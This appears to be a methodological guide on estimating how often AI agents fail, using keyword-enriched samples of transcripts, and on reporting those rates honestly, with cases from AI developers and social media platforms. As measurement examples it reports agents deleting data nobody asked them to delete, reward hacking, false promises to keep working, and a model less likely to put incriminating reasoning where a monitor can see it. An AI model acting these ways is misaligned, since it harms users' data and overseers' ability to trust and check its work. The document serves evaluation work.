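*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* applies the same idea to a subset of interesting items and divides by the total number of observations. At the invented log's estimated prevalence, a random sample would need about 7,300 transcripts to include 62 failures. About 6 in 7,300 transcripts, or 0.08%, should therefore contain a failure of a new kind, which would be about 80 transcripts in the whole log. Reading the 7,300 transcripts would take over 1,200 hours.

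The estimate of 10% is rough because it is based on a count of only six. Random variation in that count would give a range of about 4% to 21%. The estimate also depends on how finely the evaluator sorts the failures. If every failure counted as its own kind, the formula would give 100%. The estimate doesn't measure how serious the new kinds are or how many there are.

*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can guarantee a small percentage error in this estimate for every pattern of frequencies. Good-Turing works well when there are many rare kinds, but can fail when the frequencies fall off quickly from one kind to the next. If every kind in the sample has appeared at least twice, the estimate is zero, even though there may be kinds that haven't appeared yet.

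*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) states that the formula requires independent draws from one distribution. Failures found by keyword don't meet this condition. In the invented example's enriched sample, 60 of the 62 failures contain a search term, and the evaluator chose those terms from failures already seen. Familiar kinds are therefore likely to appear many times among the matches, while a kind that contains none of the terms can't appear there. If 6 of the 60 were each the only one of their kind, the formula would give 10%, but that estimate would apply only to further failures among the matches.

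Weighting the 6 as usual wouldn't solve this, because whether a kind appears once or several times depends on how heavily the evaluator sampled the transcripts that contain it. The evaluator could apply the formula to the remainder alone, where transcripts were read at random. But that sample contains only two failures, so the formula gives 2/2 (100%) if they are of different kinds and zero if they are of the same kind.

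## Reporting prevalence from an enriched sample

An evaluator who has searched, sampled and labelled a log can make several claims about it, and readers easily take one for another. In the invented example, the evaluator can report:

- cases found: 62 transcripts in which an agent permanently deleted data that nobody had asked it to delete
- a minimum number: the log of 100,000 transcripts contains at least 62 such failures
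- an estimated prevalence: about 0.8% of the transcripts in the log contain the failure, with a 95% interval of 0.6% to 1.5%.

Reporting how many cases were found only requires confirming that each one is real. That count is also a minimum for the number of cases in a log if every case comes from that log and no transcript is counted twice. Estimating prevalence requires a random sample from every stratum.

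It is easy to double count runs that have more than one label. METR lists 103 unprompted runs in MALT with reward hacking, 32 in which the model gave up early, 15 in which it reasoned about the task itself and 34 with other behaviour. These counts add up to 184, but METR's other totals imply that only 171 runs have any of these labels.

In the invented example, the evaluator has transcripts of 62 failures, so there were at least 62. The lower end of the interval, about 630, is only a probable minimum because it depends on the sampling and the statistical method.

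### What to state

A report of an estimated prevalence should state:

- the population and its dates, including anything left out, because the estimate applies only to transcripts that could have entered the sample
- the unit, because a rate per message can be many times lower than a rate per user
- the frozen search terms and the fields searched, so that someone else can repeat the search
- how many transcripts are in each stratum, how many the evaluator read, and how they chose them, because the weights depend on this
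- how many failures the evaluator found in each stratum, because two cases are much weaker evidence than sixty
- the weighted estimate and its interval
- who or what labelled the transcripts, and how often the labels were wrong or disputed, because the interval normally covers only sampling error
- what the search and the readers could not have seen, such as failures spread over several transcripts.

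The number of positive examples is worth reporting even when a chart has error bars. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (2026) describes a test of whether a monitor could spot false promises to keep working in the background. The monitor did worse on GPT-5.6 Sol than on an older model, but each of Sol's data points contained only 2 to 5 positive examples. OpenAI calls the drop highly uncertain and warns that points with no detected cases can have misleadingly small error bars.

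A prevalence estimate from a large sample still needs a confidence interval. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), OpenAI researchers had recent models write new answers in about 100,000 WildChat conversations. One bad answer in 100,000 is a rate of 0.001%, which they treat as the lowest rate they could estimate. The Wilson interval for a single case runs from about 0.0002% to 0.006%, so the true rate could be five times higher or lower than the estimate.

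### A model report

The evaluator in the invented example could write the following, with a link to the keyword list:

> We estimate that agents permanently deleted data without being asked in about 0.8% of the 100,000 transcripts in our May 2026 log (95% interval 0.6% to 1.5%). The log covers all customer conversations that month except those that customers had deleted. We searched the users' messages and the agents' messages, reasoning and tool calls with version 1 of our keyword list. We then read random samples of the transcripts that matched and of those that didn't. Two people labelled every sampled transcript without knowing whether it had matched, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They considered 13 of the 62 failures borderline, and leaving these out lowers the estimate to 0.6%. We have not corrected for failures that both readers missed. We could not detect deletions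 that left no trace in the transcript, or failures that are visible only by comparing several transcripts.

| | Matches | Remainder | Whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in the log | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Transcripts read | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Failures found | 60 | 2 | 62 |
| Borderline cases among them | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Weight of each transcript | 10 | 122.5 | |
| Estimated failures | 600 | 245 | 845 |
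| 95% interval | 480 to 730 | 70 to 890 | 630 to 1,500 |

Readers can redo the estimate from the table. Adding the ends of the two strata's intervals doesn't give the ends of the overall interval, because the true values for both strata are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once.

The paragraph rounds 0.845% to 0.8% because the interval is far too wide for a third decimal place to be meaningful. It also leaves out the raw rate of 6.2% because someone would probably quote it as the prevalence.

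### Reporting cases without a rate

Suppose the evaluator had instead collected 60 examples from user complaints, colleagues' screenshots and searches of several logs. These would support only a report of cases found:

> We have confirmed 60 examples of agents deleting data without being asked. They come from user complaints, staff reports and keyword searches of several logs, and some may come from the same incident. They show that the failure happens, but we cannot say how often or whether some models do it more than others.

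If all 60 came from different transcripts in one log, the evaluator could add that the log contains at least 60. The report should avoid phrases such as "30% of the transcripts we reviewed" and words such as "rare" or "widespread", which also imply a rate.

In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, a study of maths tutoring, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs can tell why a student got a problem wrong. They picked 100 student responses from a pool of 3,524 and deliberately oversampled three kinds of error that were hard to tell apart. They make the sample's purpose clear, saying they designed it "to diagnose classification failures rather than estimate population prevalence".

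Without that sentence, a reader might conclude that nearly half of students' errors come from misunderstanding the mathematics. The human labels attributed 45 of the 100 responses to a mistaken mathematical idea and only 6 to a slip in carrying out the right method. To estimate that share, the researchers would have to weight each response according to its chance of selection. They chose the sample using an LLM's provisional labels, so the weights would depend on how many of the 3,524 responses in the pool had each provisional label and how many of those they drew. Even a weighted estimate would apply only to that pool, which excluded the 23% of sampled responses that failed quality checks.

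Cohn and colleagues also report that their two human raters disagreed on 29 of the 100 responses and settled these without seeing the LLMs' answers. Three LLMs from different companies agreed with one another much more (kappa of 0.76 to 0.78) than with the human labels (0.52 to 0.60), because all three tended to give mistaken ideas as the cause. Agreement among several LLMs is therefore not enough to show that a report's labels are accurate.

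### Rates from AI developers

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It estimates that 0.15% of users show possible signs of suicidal planning or intent. These figures describe users in distress rather than failures by the model, but estimating them involves the same difficulties.

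OpenAI states its units and warns that the categories overlap, so the percentages can't be added together. But it gives no sample size, interval or error rates for its detector. It says in a footnote that finding a useful share of cases means accepting some false positives, and it doesn't say whether it corrected the published figures for them. If the figures are uncorrected, a detector that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 would produce the 0.01% even with no real cases. OpenAI calls the figures its best current estimates and says they may change materially. They are better read as rough orders of magnitude than as measured rates.

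In the same post, OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut undesired responses in these conversations by 65% to 80%, but it doesn't report how common they were before. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI also reports that the new model complied with its guidelines in 92% of more than 1,000 test conversations about mental health. It chose these conversations for their difficulty and says the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so the remaining 8% is not an estimate of ChatGPT's failure rate in ordinary use.

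A later OpenAI paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), comes much closer to meeting the list. Before a new model's release, the researchers estimate how often it will misbehave. They take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next answer. An LLM grader labels the answer. After the release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

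Williams and colleagues describe their population in detail. It consists of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excludes Enterprise accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and from other companies' software. They sampled uniformly, so they needed no weights, and they fixed the grader's instructions before making the estimates. The main weakness is that the rates only measure what the grader flags. They say that they validated the grading procedures, but that these may be imperfect.

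OpenAI also reports a prediction that was far too low. It concerned "calculator hacking", OpenAI's name for a model calling its web search tool as if it were a calculator. The simulation predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times higher. OpenAI attributes most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. A report should label any rate from a simulation as a forecast.

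The estimate also depends on which conversations the evaluator samples from. Sheahan and Carroll found that rates from WildChat were typically within a factor of about three of the rates in ChatGPT. For the six kinds of failure most closely related to agents' work, the errors in the WildChat rates were about 37 times larger than for the others. WildChat contains few agent tasks, so an evaluator can learn little about agents from a rate measured on it, even with a carefully drawn sample.

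### How social media platforms sample

Meta faces a similar problem when it estimates what share of content views on Facebook and Instagram were of content that breaks its rules, and its method covers most of the list. People label a sample of views, and for some kinds of violation Meta samples more heavily where violations are more likely. It publishes a 95% range, such as 0.18% to 0.20%. Two people may review the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. Meta says the figures cover the parts of the platforms that account for more than 90% of views and exclude private messages. It doesn't say how many views it samples or how often its reviewers make mistakes.

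When Meta finds too few violations for a precise estimate, it publishes only an upper limit, such as 0.04%. A simple random sample of 7,500 views with no violations would be enough to set that limit. Meta warns that the limit can move by a few hundredths of a percentage point between reports without any real change in prevalence.

Facebook used to emphasise a more flattering number, the share of the hate speech it removed that its systems had found before anyone reported it. Facebook (2021) put this share at over 97%, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. The denominator includes only content that Facebook removed, so the figure leaves out hate speech that nobody caught and doesn't measure recall. Facebook acknowledged this and called prevalence its most important metric. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes that platforms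 use stratified sampling to report actual recall without excessive labelling.

YouTube publishes a "violative view rate", which is the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, reviewers label the videos from a sample of views, and the rate excludes spam. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* explains the focus on views by noting that a bad video that stays up for more than a day but gets 100 views may do less harm than one that gets thousands in a few hours. Google hired a statistician, Barnett, to review the method, and he called it "thoroughly sensible" in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021). He worked from company documents, interviews and summary data, so his review is evidence about the method more than about any particular quarter's figure.

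Pinterest's system samples by risk score and produces a weighted prevalence estimate with a 95% interval every day. Dobi and colleagues publish enough for outsiders to judge the method, but they report only relative results because they treat the actual prevalence of violations as confidential.

### Questions to ask about someone else's figure

If an answer on the right applies to a figure, the figure can't be used as a rate for the stated population, but the cases behind it may still be real and worth investigating.

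| Question | Disqualifying answer |
|---|---|
| What is the denominator? | Only the transcripts that a search matched, or only the failures that someone caught |
| Could any transcript in the population have entered the sample? | No, nobody sampled the ones the search didn't match |
| How did the evaluator choose what to read? | By hand, or at random but with different chances and no weights |
| Do the top and bottom of the fraction count the same thing? | No, it divides failed messages by transcripts |
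| Where did the conversations come from? | A test set of difficult cases |
| Who confirmed the failures? | Nobody, the figure counts a scanner's flags and its error rates are unknown |
| How many failures did the evaluator find? | None, so the figure is an upper limit |

A missing answer is less serious than a disqualifying one, but it means the reader can't tell whether the figure is a rate. Facebook's 97% fails because of its denominator. OpenAI's 0.07% might pass every test, but the company hasn't published enough for outsiders to check.

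### Comparing releases

Comparing two good prevalence estimates can be misleading if the labelling changed between them, even when their ranges don't overlap. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the rise to better training and new procedures for its reviewers, which affected how they labelled the samples. Its next reports will also use AI tools to measure prevalence, which could cause another jump. An evaluator who changes labelling methods can apply the new method to the old sample as well, and publish both results.

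Changing the search terms matters less, because it doesn't bias a weighted estimate. Dobi and colleagues check this whenever they update the risk score used for sampling, by calculating prevalence with the old and new scores and confirming that the results agree within their uncertainty. But the numbers of matches and of failures among them can be compared between releases only if the terms and searched fields stay the same. It is safest to keep the terms, strata and labelling rules fixed for both releases, and to redo the analysis of the old log if any of them has to change.

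Even then, the difference may be too small to detect. Suppose the company in the invented example releases a new version of its agent, and the same list matches 1,500 of the next 100,000 transcripts. The evaluator again reads 200 matches and 800 other transcripts, and finds 40 failures among the matches and 2 among the others. The estimated prevalence falls from 0.85% to 0.55%. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the change runs roughly from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 0.2. But the estimated number of failures among the matches has halved, from 600 to 300, and that drop is too large to be chance. The evaluator can report this drop, as long as they add that the new version may simply describe its mistakes in different words.

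Rates also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was in use than they changed from that model to the next. Some of this variation may be due to OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions. Comparing the last week of one release with the first week of another could therefore be misleading.

Testing many kinds of failure at once adds false alarms. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI tests each change from GPT-5.5 at a significance level of 0.1 and says it doesn't correct for the number of tests. If it tested 20 categories, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4, about two would appear to change by chance. OpenAI also says it had changed its simulation too much to check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 fairly. Keeping a working copy of the old procedure would have allowed a fair check.

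OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes scores for older models alongside Astra's and warns readers not to compare them with scores from earlier cards, since its policies, graders and datasets change. It also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing flags is fair only if the monitor catches the same share of each model's failures. In the equivalent test of Sol, OpenAI's monitor judged the model's reasoning, and OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. The monitor may therefore have missed a larger share of Astra's failures. But OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra behaves better, so a real improvement is likely. To measure it, people would have to read random samples of both models' unflagged tasks.
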